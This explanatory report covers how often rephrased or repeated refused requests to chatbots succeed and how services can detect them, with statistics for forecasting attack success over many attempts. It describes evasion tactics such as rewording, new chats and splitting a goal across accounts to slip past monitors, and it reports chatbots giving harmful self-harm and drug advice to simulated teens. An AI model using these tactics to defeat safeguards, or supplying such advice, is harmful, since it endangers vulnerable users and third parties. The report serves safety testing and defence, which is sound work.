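# Repeated rephrasing of refused requests: how often it succeeds and how chat services can detect it

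## Why one refusal does not settle a request

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that companies train on huge amounts of text and then train further to be helpful and to turn down some requests. A chatbot should refuse requests for methods of self-harm or for help building a weapon, for example. But after a refusal, the user can send the request again, change the wording, or open a new chat. A service that refuses nine times and answers on the tenth has still given out the information. Each request someone sends for the same forbidden content is an *attempt*, reworded or not. *Rephrasing* is asking again in different words or with a different stated reason.

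Anyone who tests or builds safeguards against repeated rephrasing has to find out how likely a later attempt is to succeed and whether the service links it to earlier attempts. Both depend on how a chatbot produces an answer.

### The same request can get different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable one. If a hypothetical borderline request had a 97% chance of being refused, a user who sent it 100 times with the same wording would get something other than a refusal about three times.

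Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes what remains mostly to server load. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and batch size can change the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different result. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model outputs.

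In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1.

Those figures overstate the danger somewhat, because a change from a refusal to a partial answer with warnings counts as a flip, and some flips come only from inconsistent labelling by the model that classifies the replies. Instability also varied widely by topic. Larsen counts a request as unstable when fewer than 16 of its 20 replies share a label. By that measure, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, and none of the 15 about self-harm were. The self-harm result is encouraging,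 but 15 requests are too few to rely on, and these models are far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots.

A test with more repeats found a larger effect, though on an older model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without tricks or rewording. With one response per request, they counted no successes. With 100 responses per request, their stricter *judge* (the person, classifier or model that decides whether a response counts as a success for the attacker) found a harmful answer for half of the requests. Nguyen and colleagues call this probabilistic suppression, meaning that safety training made the harmful answer rare without removing it, so the chance of getting it at least once grows with the number of attempts.

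### Refusals come from more than one place

A model's trained refusals are only one layer of protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three layers for its Astra model: trained refusals, separate classifiers (smaller programs that flag dangerous text), and offline detection and disruption of threats. Training can improve the first layer a lot. On OpenAI's own tests for cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model, which is why the other layers exist. A model can also respond safely without refusing outright, by giving a *safe completion* that withholds the dangerous part of an answer and helps with the rest.

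Refusals look different in the data depending on which layer produced them. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal that the model writes itself arrives as ordinary text. When a classifier steps in, the response carries a machine-readable refusal code but is still marked successful, so it does not show up in error rates. A failed input check returns an error. Counting only the refusal codes therefore misses the refusals that the model writes itself.

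A repeated request is weak evidence of bad intent, because classifiers block plenty of legitimate work and software routinely retries it. In the same guide, Anthropic warns developers that resending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal, and advises them to retry it on a different Claude model, which they can do automatically.

### A new conversation usually starts blank

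A model does not learn from the chat it has just had. Its input is the text that the service sends it, normally the current conversation and some standing instructions. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, describes the interface to Claude as stateless by default, which means that the developer's software sends the whole history with every request. An optional beta feature keeps the history on Anthropic's side, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. If the software leaves an earlier refusal out of the history, the model cannot take it into account in its next answer.

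Consumer chatbots also add memory. Claude can search a user's past chats and carry remembered context into new ones. ChatGPT has a similar feature, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that it does not retain every detail or search the user's history for every response. ChatGPT's memory is meant to personalise answers and is not a reliable log of refused requests.

A ChatGPT user can start a temporary chat without memory or custom instructions, but according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the service may still use limited safety-relevant context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. Whether a new chat starts blank therefore depends on the product and the topic, so a tester has to check this for the service being tested.

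### Four ways of asking again

For example, a school sets a take-home history exam of twenty questions and gives its students a study chatbot. Teachers have loaded the answer key into the chatbot and instructed it to withhold the key until Friday. On Tuesday a student asks for the key, and the chatbot refuses.

The student can send the same words again and hope that the model answers this time. If the student presses the regenerate button, the refusal is normally dropped from the model's input, so the model writes the new reply from the same input as the first. If the student types the request again below the refusal, the refusal stays in the input.

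The student can instead reword the request in the same conversation, asking for "the marking guide" and explaining that it is for revision. The conversation then contains both versions and the model's refusal. This may help the safeguard, because models tend to keep refusing while an earlier refusal is still in the conversation, a tendency called *refusal inertia*.

A student whose request was refused on Tuesday can start a new conversation on Wednesday and use what they remember of the failed attempt to write a better request. Unless the service adds memory or safety context, the model receives the new request without any record of the earlier refusal.

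The last way is *decomposition*, splitting the goal into parts that each look harmless. Without mentioning the key again, the student asks when a treaty was signed, then who opposed a certain reform, and so on through all twenty questions. Any history student might ask any of these, but the answers, written down in order, make up the key. The student can collect them in one conversation or in twenty, or share the work with classmates who have their own accounts.

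Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how much plain rewording achieves within one conversation. Their paper, *SoK*, is a "systematization of knowledge", a survey meant to organize a research field. They tested four models in three ways: a direct harmful request, the same request with minor rewording after each refusal, and a conversation planned in advance to lead up to the request.

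| Model | Direct request | Reworded after refusal | Planned conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence raised the success rate by half for GPT-4o and by four-fifths for Llama-3.3-70B, the two models that refused most reliably. That is a large increase for a method that takes no skill. Li and colleagues call the first two columns comparable, which is true only relative to the third. All four models are well behind current ones, so the pattern is more informative than the exact percentages.

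### How much history a safeguard covers

A safeguard can examine a single message, an exchange (a request and its response), a whole conversation, or everything an account has done. Filters that judge one message or one response alone are *per-message safeguards*. They are simple and cheap to run, but they fail when the meaning depends on other messages. If the study chatbot replies "1B, 2D, 3A", a filter that reads only the reply cannot identify it as a leaked answer key, although the leak is obvious alongside the request for the key.

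Anthropic tried this change, from judging single messages to judging the exchange, in its filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing a pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for responses, with a single classifier that judges the response in the context of the conversation. Paid testers trying to break both systems found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 to the new one, about half the rate. The drop is in the expected direction, though two is a small number to base a rate on. The new classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

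*Conversation-level tracking* lets earlier turns change the decision on a later one. In self-harm cases, this may be the only way to decide correctly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary alone can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. *Cross-conversation tracking* does the same with the user's other chats. OpenAI also applies it to cyber misuse. For accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of requests and the monitoring systems use more context.

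A safeguard needs different levels depending on how the person asks. Li and colleagues sorted 45 published attack methods by how the attacker arranges the harmful aim, and worked out how much of the interaction a monitor must cover to detect that aim. Their "turn" level includes both message and exchange, their "session" level is the conversation, and their "cross-session" level joins several conversations. The session level is enough to recognise a conversation that builds towards a harmful request, but detecting a goal split across separate conversations requires the cross-session level.

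Persistent rewording is harder to place. Li and colleagues list many methods that keep the target fixed and vary the approach as detectable within a single turn, yet they write in their discussion that such methods commonly need the session level. Both can be true. A reworded request for the answer key is still a request for the answer key, and a good filter can catch it with no history at all. What no filter can learn from that message is that it is the student's sixth try. Applied to the four ways of asking, the distinction looks like this:

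| Way of asking again | Narrowest level that can reveal the aim | Narrowest level that can reveal the persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Same words resent | Message | Conversation, or account if the user opens new chats |
| Rewording in the same conversation | Message if the wording is plain, otherwise exchange or conversation | Conversation |
| Rewording in a new conversation | Message if the wording is plain, otherwise exchange or conversation | Account |
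| Goal split into parts | Conversation, or account if the parts are in separate chats | Same as for the aim |

More history gives a service a second chance to catch the attacks in the first three rows, which a per-message safeguard could have caught, but it may be the only way to catch decomposition. The cross-session part of the scheme is based on reasoning rather than experiments. Li and colleagues tested only attacks within one conversation because they found no implementations of the others that suited controlled tests.

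Monitoring by account also has limits. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who creates as many accounts as needed and gives each one a harmless-looking piece of the task, while a standard monitor judges each context separately. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) takes the distinction between an account and a person from older work on fake identities in computer networks. A safeguard that looks only at individual accounts cannot catch the student whose nineteen classmates help.

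### The price of looking further back

A monitor that looks at more history also has more chances to wrongly flag someone. A classmate who is honestly revising may ask the study chatbot the same twenty questions in the same order, and a monitor that links those questions will flag the classmate too. The share of harmless conversations that a safeguard wrongly flags or blocks is its *false-positive rate*. Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic, or 3,800 exchanges per million, while the final system that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged 0.05%, or 500 per million. Some of those flags will have been correct, so the false-positive rates are lower than these figures. But almost all traffic is harmless, so for a service with a billion users, even a small difference in the rate affects many people.

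OpenAI tested giving ChatGPT short notes on safety-relevant context from a user's earlier conversations. It reported 39% better safe-response performance in simulated suicide and self-harm cases that ran across several chats. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes. The result is promising, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. A preference test on everyday chats would also reveal little about the effect on the harmless users most likely to be treated with unneeded caution, such as a nurse, novelist or worried parent whose question resembles a dangerous one. It therefore remains unclear whether looking at more history stops more harm while keeping the burden on harmless users acceptable to a service.

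## Establish who keeps asking after a refusal

Whether that burden is acceptable depends on who is asking again, and very different people can send the same message. Suppose four people ask a chatbot how much of a common medicine is dangerous, and all four ask again after it refuses.

Some people who keep asking after a refusal are thinking about suicide, and a second request may mean that the danger is growing. The service has to withhold the dangerous detail, but a refusal alone is not enough. It also has to keep the person talking and steer them towards someone who can help.

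Another user wants to poison a relative. The service should withhold the same detail, but offering the user a crisis line won't protect the relative, who isn't in the conversation. A record of repeated attempts matters more here because it may justify restricting the account.

Some people who keep asking after a refusal are testing the chatbot for a safety team, for a newspaper or on a dare. They mean no harm, but they may send hundreds of attempts and can dominate any count of repeated requests.

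The last of the four is looking after an elderly parent who has just taken the evening pills twice. The refusal was a mistake. When the carer asks again and explains why, the service has the information it lacked and should help.

Treating every repeat as an attack fails the carer and may drive away the person in crisis, but accepting any explanation helps the poisoner, who can invent one, as can someone in crisis. A service therefore can't decide how to respond by counting attempts. It would help to know which of these people it meets most often and what they do after a refusal.

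### What people do next

Most public evidence on real users comes from two collections of chat logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demo site where visitors try out models, and WildChat from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations.

*Refusal Aversion in the Wild* (RAW; Kireyev, 2026) used both to measure whether a refusal makes people leave. Directly comparing refused conversations with answered ones is misleading because people who send risky requests often leave early whatever the reply. Users of Koala-13B, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Adjusting for what they had asked cut the gap to about 3 points.

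The adjustment relies on the randomness of sampling. Near-identical requests with different outcomes form a natural experiment, because chance decided which users were refused. In the logs of one GPT-4 Turbo version, for example, ten conversations open with the same request for fan fiction, and the model refused nine times and answered once.

Kireyev kept only conversations whose opening message scored above a low threshold on OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates how risky a text is. A language model labelled each first reply as a refusal or not. Software also turned each opening message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which makes similar requests easy to find. From these, Kireyev estimated

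E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Here T = 1 means the model refused the opening request. Y(1) is 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is defined the same way for an answer. The formula gives the average effect of refusing, over the conversations in which the model refused.

The estimate is right only if chance alone determines which requests are refused among those with matching content and risk scores. A hidden difference, such as a writing style that provokes refusals and is more common among impatient users, would bias it. Kireyev calculated that for six of the 13 most precise estimates, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result, while a weaker one could overturn the others.

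The data cover 354,127 conversations with 15 models. Kireyev analysed each model separately in each set of logs, which gave 19 combinations, and 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, refusals had no distinguishable effect. The result depends on the users as well as the model. With the same version of GPT-4o, the share fell by 7.6 points in general WildChat traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample of riskier requests.

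Refusals discourage some people, at least for that conversation, but someone who opens a new chat also counts as having left. In the three largest samples of risky requests, Kireyev paired refused requests with the most similar answered ones. Both requests came from the same IP address in 77 to 84% of pairs. Some of those users were probably reusing a favourite template, and the answered request may have come first. Still, many people send nearly the same request in more than one conversation.

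In one deployment, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a refusal appeared to raise rather than lower the share of users who continued. The increase was 8.2 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −5.9 to +22.2, so the true effect could be zero. Kireyev traced the increase to persistent users. In the paired comparison the effect was 7.0 points, and it fell to 1.9 when each pair had to come from two different users. In that deployment, 41% of the follow-up messages after a refusal were empty, compared with at most 5.5% in any other. An empty message only prompts the model to reply again, so a monitor that looks for reworded text would not count it as an attempt.

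Kireyev also had a language model sort the follow-up messages by type. Leaving out the empty ones, the shares across the 13 combinations were:

| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rewords or refines the request | 58% | 83% |
| Tries to trick or pressure the model | 20% | 7% |
| Starts a new topic | 10% | 8% |
| Complains | 8% | 1% |
| Thanks, small talk or other | 4% | 2% |

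The top row shows that people return to the same request more often after an answer than after a refusal, because refining a request is how most people use a chatbot. A detector can distinguish refused users from answered users better by looking for trickery and complaints than by looking for repeated requests.

These percentages cover only people who continued after a refusal. In the 13 combinations, models refused about 22,200 opening requests, and the user sent another message in 3,046 of those conversations. If empty messages count as retries, people tried again in the same conversation after about 11% of refusals. This figure is rough because it combines very different models and leaves out retries in new chats. It also counts only the next message, so it doesn't measure how many people made a third or tenth attempt.

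### How far the logs can be trusted

Refusals are rare in ordinary traffic. Kireyev found that 2 to 6% of replies in the general WildChat samples were refusals, depending on the model, and 6 to 22% in LMSYS. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports lower shares, under 1% in WildChat and about 2.5% in LMSYS. Any quoted refusal rate needs a definition of refusal, because the two studies counted differently. Liu and colleagues grouped similar replies and picked out the cluster of refusals, whereas Kireyev had a model label each reply and included refusals that cite a lack of ability.

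Liu and colleagues also checked whether refusals explain why people push back, and found that they mostly don't. Refusals were about as common before negative feedback, a category that includes rewording, as they were elsewhere. Most people who reword a request are unhappy with an answer they got. A monitor that flags rewording without checking for an earlier refusal will therefore mostly flag people who were never refused.

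The logs are also old. They run from April 2023 to July 2025, and the newest model in them is GPT-4.1 mini. Kireyev warns that users of both sites skew towards enthusiasts and testers, so the effects may differ in size on consumer products. The study is good evidence that some people retry and that refusals discourage others. It is weak evidence about people in crisis, because they are probably a tiny part of this traffic and Kireyev did not analyse them separately.

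### Tests with simulated people in crisis

Researchers studying how chatbots treat people in crisis usually pose as such people or have software do so. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, opened three ChatGPT accounts as invented 13-year-olds. One was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, one was fixated on losing weight, and one was interested in alcohol and drugs. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) describes 60 prompts. The group also sent each prompt 20 times through OpenAI's developer interface and classed 53% of the 1,200 responses as harmful. When ChatGPT refused, the testers found it easy to get an answer by giving a different reason for asking.

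ChatGPT typically warned against the risky behaviour and then gave detailed, personalised plans for it, according to *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), an Associated Press report carried by PBS that covers more than three hours of the exchanges.

The 53% is an average over responses. For someone who keeps asking, it matters more how many of the 60 prompts got a harmful answer at least once in 20 tries, and the average is consistent with anything from about 32 to all 60. Schoene and Canca of Northeastern University also found in 2025 that several widely used chatbots could stop refusing self-harm requests as a conversation went on.

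The next model brought no clear improvement at first. In October 2025, Booth (2025), in *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*, reported on a CCDH follow-up that put the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful responses and GPT-4o gave 52, a difference that could be chance with 120 prompts. OpenAI updated GPT-5 that month. On a deliberately hard set of test cases about self-harm intent, OpenAI scored the August version at 0.874 and the October version at 0.933, so failures fell by almost half.

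Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published results from a much larger test of later models in August 2026. The test used more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Software simulated 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them designed as difficult edge cases. Automated judges scored the models on 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike, and sent Transluce anonymised patterns instead of the conversations.

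Transluce found that the newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and more often connected people with human support. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test the older models only through developer interfaces, not the apps most people had used, so the size of the improvement for ordinary users is less certain.

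The remaining failures are less obvious. Recent models still help with some writing and practical tasks even when the details suggest that the user is at risk. Axios reports that help and harm increasingly appear in the same response, so a model may urge someone to seek support and still supply the material they asked for. A test that passes every reply containing a crisis line would miss this. Transluce found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, models were generally no safer in consumer chatbots than through the developer interface.

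Two other reports describe similar weaknesses. *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, 2026) covers a test by the company Mpathic of six models, which mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. Transluce found that referrals had become more common, but they may still be unreliable.

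Someone who asks once and is refused is therefore much less likely to get plainly dangerous content today than in early 2025. It is less clear how much this protects a person who keeps asking, because Transluce's main results count conversations in which a behaviour appeared, without distinguishing whether it appeared on the first attempt or only on the sixth. Transluce's method would suit an experiment on this, since it can replay the same simulated user against any model.

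### What the lawsuits can show

The best-known account of one person's long use of a chatbot in crisis comes from a lawsuit. In August 2025, Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at age 16. They allege that ChatGPT validated, encouraged and helped with Adam's suicidal plans (Tech Justice Law Project press release, 2025). The family's side counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, and says OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content (Fortune, 2025).

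OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the company said in its court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyers also argue that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. The family disputes that account and accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

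These numbers don't show whether there were a handful of attempts or dozens. A mention of suicide may be part of a request for dangerous information, but it may also be a confession, a plea for help or a reply to something the chatbot brought up. A referral to a helpline isn't necessarily a refusal, because a chatbot can give a referral and still answer.

If its quotations are accurate, a complaint can establish that a particular failure happened, the order of the messages and what the company's own systems detected. If OpenAI's systems did identify 377 messages, investigators can ask what the company did with that information, especially since OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations. But one case cannot establish how common such failures are, and it is up to the court to decide whether ChatGPT caused the death.

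Outsiders can't count the attempts themselves either, because OpenAI submitted the full transcripts to the court under seal. It accused the family's lawyers of quoting only selected excerpts. There are good reasons to seal the transcripts, since OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* points out that these cases involve private information that needs sensitive handling in public. But readers are left with two partial accounts and no way to check one against the other.

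More cases have followed. OpenAI reports that a court has coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and Florida has filed its own suit. These cases may eventually make more transcripts public, but only from situations that ended badly enough to reach a court. The transcripts would reveal little about people who asked several times and then got help.

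### How many attempts people in crisis make

Nobody has published how many people keep asking after a refusal. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was over a million people a week out of more than 800 million, according to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*. The estimate does not cover how many of them asked for something the chatbot refused, or how often they asked again.

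Public logs contain too few relevant conversations to fill the gap. The medical reference service epocrates describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. In 0.21% of them, or about 1,300, an identifiable real person was seeking help with a psychological problem. The share rose to 4.90% when every conversation with any mental-health content was counted. If, for illustration, the chatbot refused something in a tenth of those 1,300 conversations and people then tried again 11% of the time, as in Kireyev's logs, there would be about 14 conversations to study, and not all of them would involve a crisis.

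OpenAI and Anthropic have far more data. They have already scanned real chats to improve Transluce's simulated users, so they could probably count how many times people try again after a refusal, both within a conversation and across an account, without releasing anyone's messages. Until one of them does, testers can only guess whether a person in crisis would make five, twenty or a hundred attempts.

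## Estimate success by number of attempts

The difference between five attempts and a hundred matters even when each attempt is very unlikely to work. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of obtaining the forbidden content, and that no attempt affects the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two in a row both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so the chance of success within N attempts is

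1 − (1 − p)^N

If an attempt works once in a hundred times, p is 0.01 and the chance grows like this:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 90 | 60% |
| 300 | 95% |

Up to about ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is close to N × p. After that it grows more slowly, because a second success adds nothing once the user has the answer. For small p, the chance depends almost entirely on N × p, so halving p helps as much as halving the number of attempts. For example, when p is 1%, a user who makes 90 attempts has a 60% chance of success. Better training that cuts p to 0.5% would lower that to 36%, and so would stopping the user after 45 attempts.

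A run of refusals proves little, because by the same formula a request with p = 0.01 will be refused 100 times in a row more than a third of the time. With p = 0.03, this would still happen about one time in twenty, so a tester who sees no success in 100 attempts can only conclude that p is probably below 3%.

The formula applies when someone sends the same words again in new chats without memory, so that only chance changes the reply. It also applies when someone rewords the request at random, in which case p is the average over all the wordings they might pick. It doesn't apply when someone continues a conversation that still contains the refusal, or uses each refusal to decide what to try next.

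### Why an average chance misleads

Testers usually try many different requests. Their standard measure, *ASR@N* (attack success rate at N attempts), is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts obtains the forbidden content.

The formula can forecast ASR@N from ASR@1 only if every request has the same chance of success. Suppose a test gives an ASR@1 of 1%. If every request has a 1% chance per attempt, ASR@90 is 60%. But if half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 2% of the time, ASR@1 is still 1%, while ASR@90 is only 42%, because 84% of the vulnerable half succeed at least once in 90 attempts. In this second case, ASR@N can never pass 50%, however many attempts are made.

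| Attempts | ASR@N if every request has p = 0.01 | ASR@N if half have p = 0 and half p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 90 | 60% | 42% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

At ten attempts per request, these two situations have nearly the same ASR@N, but at 1,000 attempts one forecast is double the other. Putting the average p into the formula overstates ASR@N for every N above 1 whenever p differs between requests. ASR@N counts each request once, however often it succeeds, so repeated successes on weak requests raise the average p without raising ASR@N.

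Inferring p from the success rate at a high N is just as risky. For example, half of the requests that Nguyen and colleagues tested produced a harmful answer within 100 responses. If every request had the same p, it would be about 0.007, and nearly all of them would produce a harmful answer within 1,000 responses. But the test would give almost the same result if half the requests had p = 0.05 and the others had p = 0, and then only half would produce a harmful answer even within 1,000 responses. Nguyen and colleagues warn that success within 100 responses does not itself estimate the chance per response.

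The two cases differ in the number of successes per request. With p = 0.05, a vulnerable request would typically succeed about five times in 100 attempts, whereas with p = 0.007, most of the requests that succeeded at all would do so only once. Testers therefore need to record the count for each request, and one attempt per request is not enough. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that a single attempt can only give a failure rate of 0 or 1.

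The average is the right number for someone who tries a new wording every time without learning from the results. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied this case, mostly as researchers at Anthropic. For each piece of forbidden information, they had a model write 100,000 different queries. Each query has its own chance of working, so the chance that at least one of N queries works is

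1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

For queries picked at random, this is equivalent to using the average p each time. That average is hard to measure because much of the risk tends to come from a few unusually effective queries, which a small test is likely to miss. Jones and colleagues took the ten highest values of p in a small test and extrapolated how the highest would rise with more queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

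Accuracy to within a factor of ten is enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not to compare two similar models. The tests used Claude models from 2024, and most measured the probability of a specific harmful text, which takes less compute than judging whole answers.

### Forecast with SABER

A tester can calculate ASR@N directly from recorded attempts. Suppose 3 of 100 recorded attempts at a request succeeded. If the tester picks ten of the 100 at random, the chance that they include at least one success is 27%. Averaging that chance over all the requests gives ASR@10. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this calculation needs at least N recorded attempts for each request. Measuring ASR@1,000 on 159 requests would take 159,000 attempts, and a judge would have to label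 every reply.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SABER, a method that requires running fewer attempts. It estimates how the chance of success varies from request to request and uses that to forecast the success rate for larger numbers of attempts.

SABER uses a Beta distribution to describe how the chance of success varies across requests. This curve shows how common each chance between 0 and 1 is, and two numbers, alpha (α) and beta (β), set its shape. A small α means that many requests have a chance very close to 0, and a large β means that few have a high chance. The average chance is α / (α + β).

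With α = 0.4 and β = 4, for example, the average chance is 0.4 / 4.4, or about 9%, but it varies widely between requests. About 30% of the requests have a chance below 1 in 100, and 12% are below 1 in 1,000.

The method has three steps, with a choice at the end:

1. Send every test request n times, for example 100, and count the successes for each one.
2. Let software find the α and β that make those counts most likely. It works with the counts because 0 successes in 100 is weaker evidence than 0 in 10,000, even though both give a rate of zero.
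3. Extrapolate to a larger N, either from α and β alone or from the ASR@n that the test measured.

The formula that needs only α and β is

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. For α = 0.4 and β = 4, the part in square brackets is about 1.69. At N = 1,000, N^(−0.4) is about 0.063. Multiplying the two gives 0.107, the share of requests that still haven't succeeded, so ASR@1,000 is about 89%.

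This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in N cuts the share of unbroken requests to about 40% of what it was. The formula is an approximation for large N. At N = 1 it gives an impossible −69%, when the exact answer is the average chance, 9%. For small N, Feng and colleagues replace N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which gives 9% at N = 1.

The other option, anchoring, starts from the measured value:

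ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If the test found an ASR@100 of 74%, 26% of the requests were unbroken. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 multiplies that share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4, which leaves about 10% unbroken and gives an ASR@1,000 of about 90%. Anchoring doesn't use β, so an error in β can't affect the forecast. Anchoring was also the most accurate version in most of the tests.

The table compares this example with what a tester would predict by giving every request the average chance of 9%.

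| Attempts | Beta distribution, α = 0.4 and β = 4 | Every request at the average, 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 89% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | almost 100% |

A service should use the average column to estimate the chance that at least one person will get a harmful answer when many people each send one request picked at random from the set. With 100 people, this is almost certain. It should use the Beta forecast column to estimate how often one person succeeds by repeating a single random request, which is 74% of the time with 100 attempts.

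### How accurate the forecasts are

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using all twelve combinations of three automated attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. For each combination, they sent every request 10,000 times to establish the true success rates. They then forecast ASR@1,000 using only 100 attempts per request.

The anchored forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The baseline puts each request's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of attempts. If a request failed in all 100 attempts, the baseline sets p to zero and predicts that it will never succeed, although many such requests do succeed within 1,000 attempts. In one combination, the true attack success rate within 1,000 attempts (ASR@1,000) was 75%. The baseline forecast 63%, and SABER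 forecast 74%.

Nine of SABER's twelve forecasts were too low, by as much as 6 points, and two were too high. Anyone setting a safety limit should therefore treat its forecasts as slightly optimistic.

The tests also showed that ranking attacks by a single attempt can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had an ASR@1 of about 27% and another about 15%, according to the fitted curves. By 15 attempts the second attack had overtaken the first, and at 1,000 attempts it reached 93% while the first reached 75%. The first attack worked often on some requests and hardly ever on others, so further attempts helped it less. A tester who kept only the attack with the higher ASR@1 would have discarded the one that succeeded more often over many attempts.

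A tester can also solve the formula for the number of attempts needed to reach a given ASR. For a target of 95%, SABER predicted 466 attempts in one case where the true number was 484, and 382 in another where it was 320. In the worked example with α = 0.4, reaching 95% would take more than 6,000 attempts. When α is larger, ASR rises faster with the number of attempts, so reaching the target takes fewer of them. One passage of the paper mistakenly states the opposite, but its formulas and results show that a larger α is worse for the defender.

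For a fixed total number of attempts, testing more requests can give a more stable estimate than making more attempts on each. In a simulation with α = 0.4, β = 4 and a total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues got the most stable estimate of α from about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. Microsoft's SABER page offers the method as an open-source Python package that needs only the numbers of successes and attempts for each request.

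These estimates depend on the Beta curve being roughly the right shape. It passed a statistical test in nine of the twelve combinations, was borderline in one and failed in two. Feng and colleagues link the poor fits to unusually many requests that almost never or almost always succeeded. Fitted values are also specific to one combination of attack, model, judge and request set, so an α measured on requests about fraud is weak evidence about requests about self-harm.

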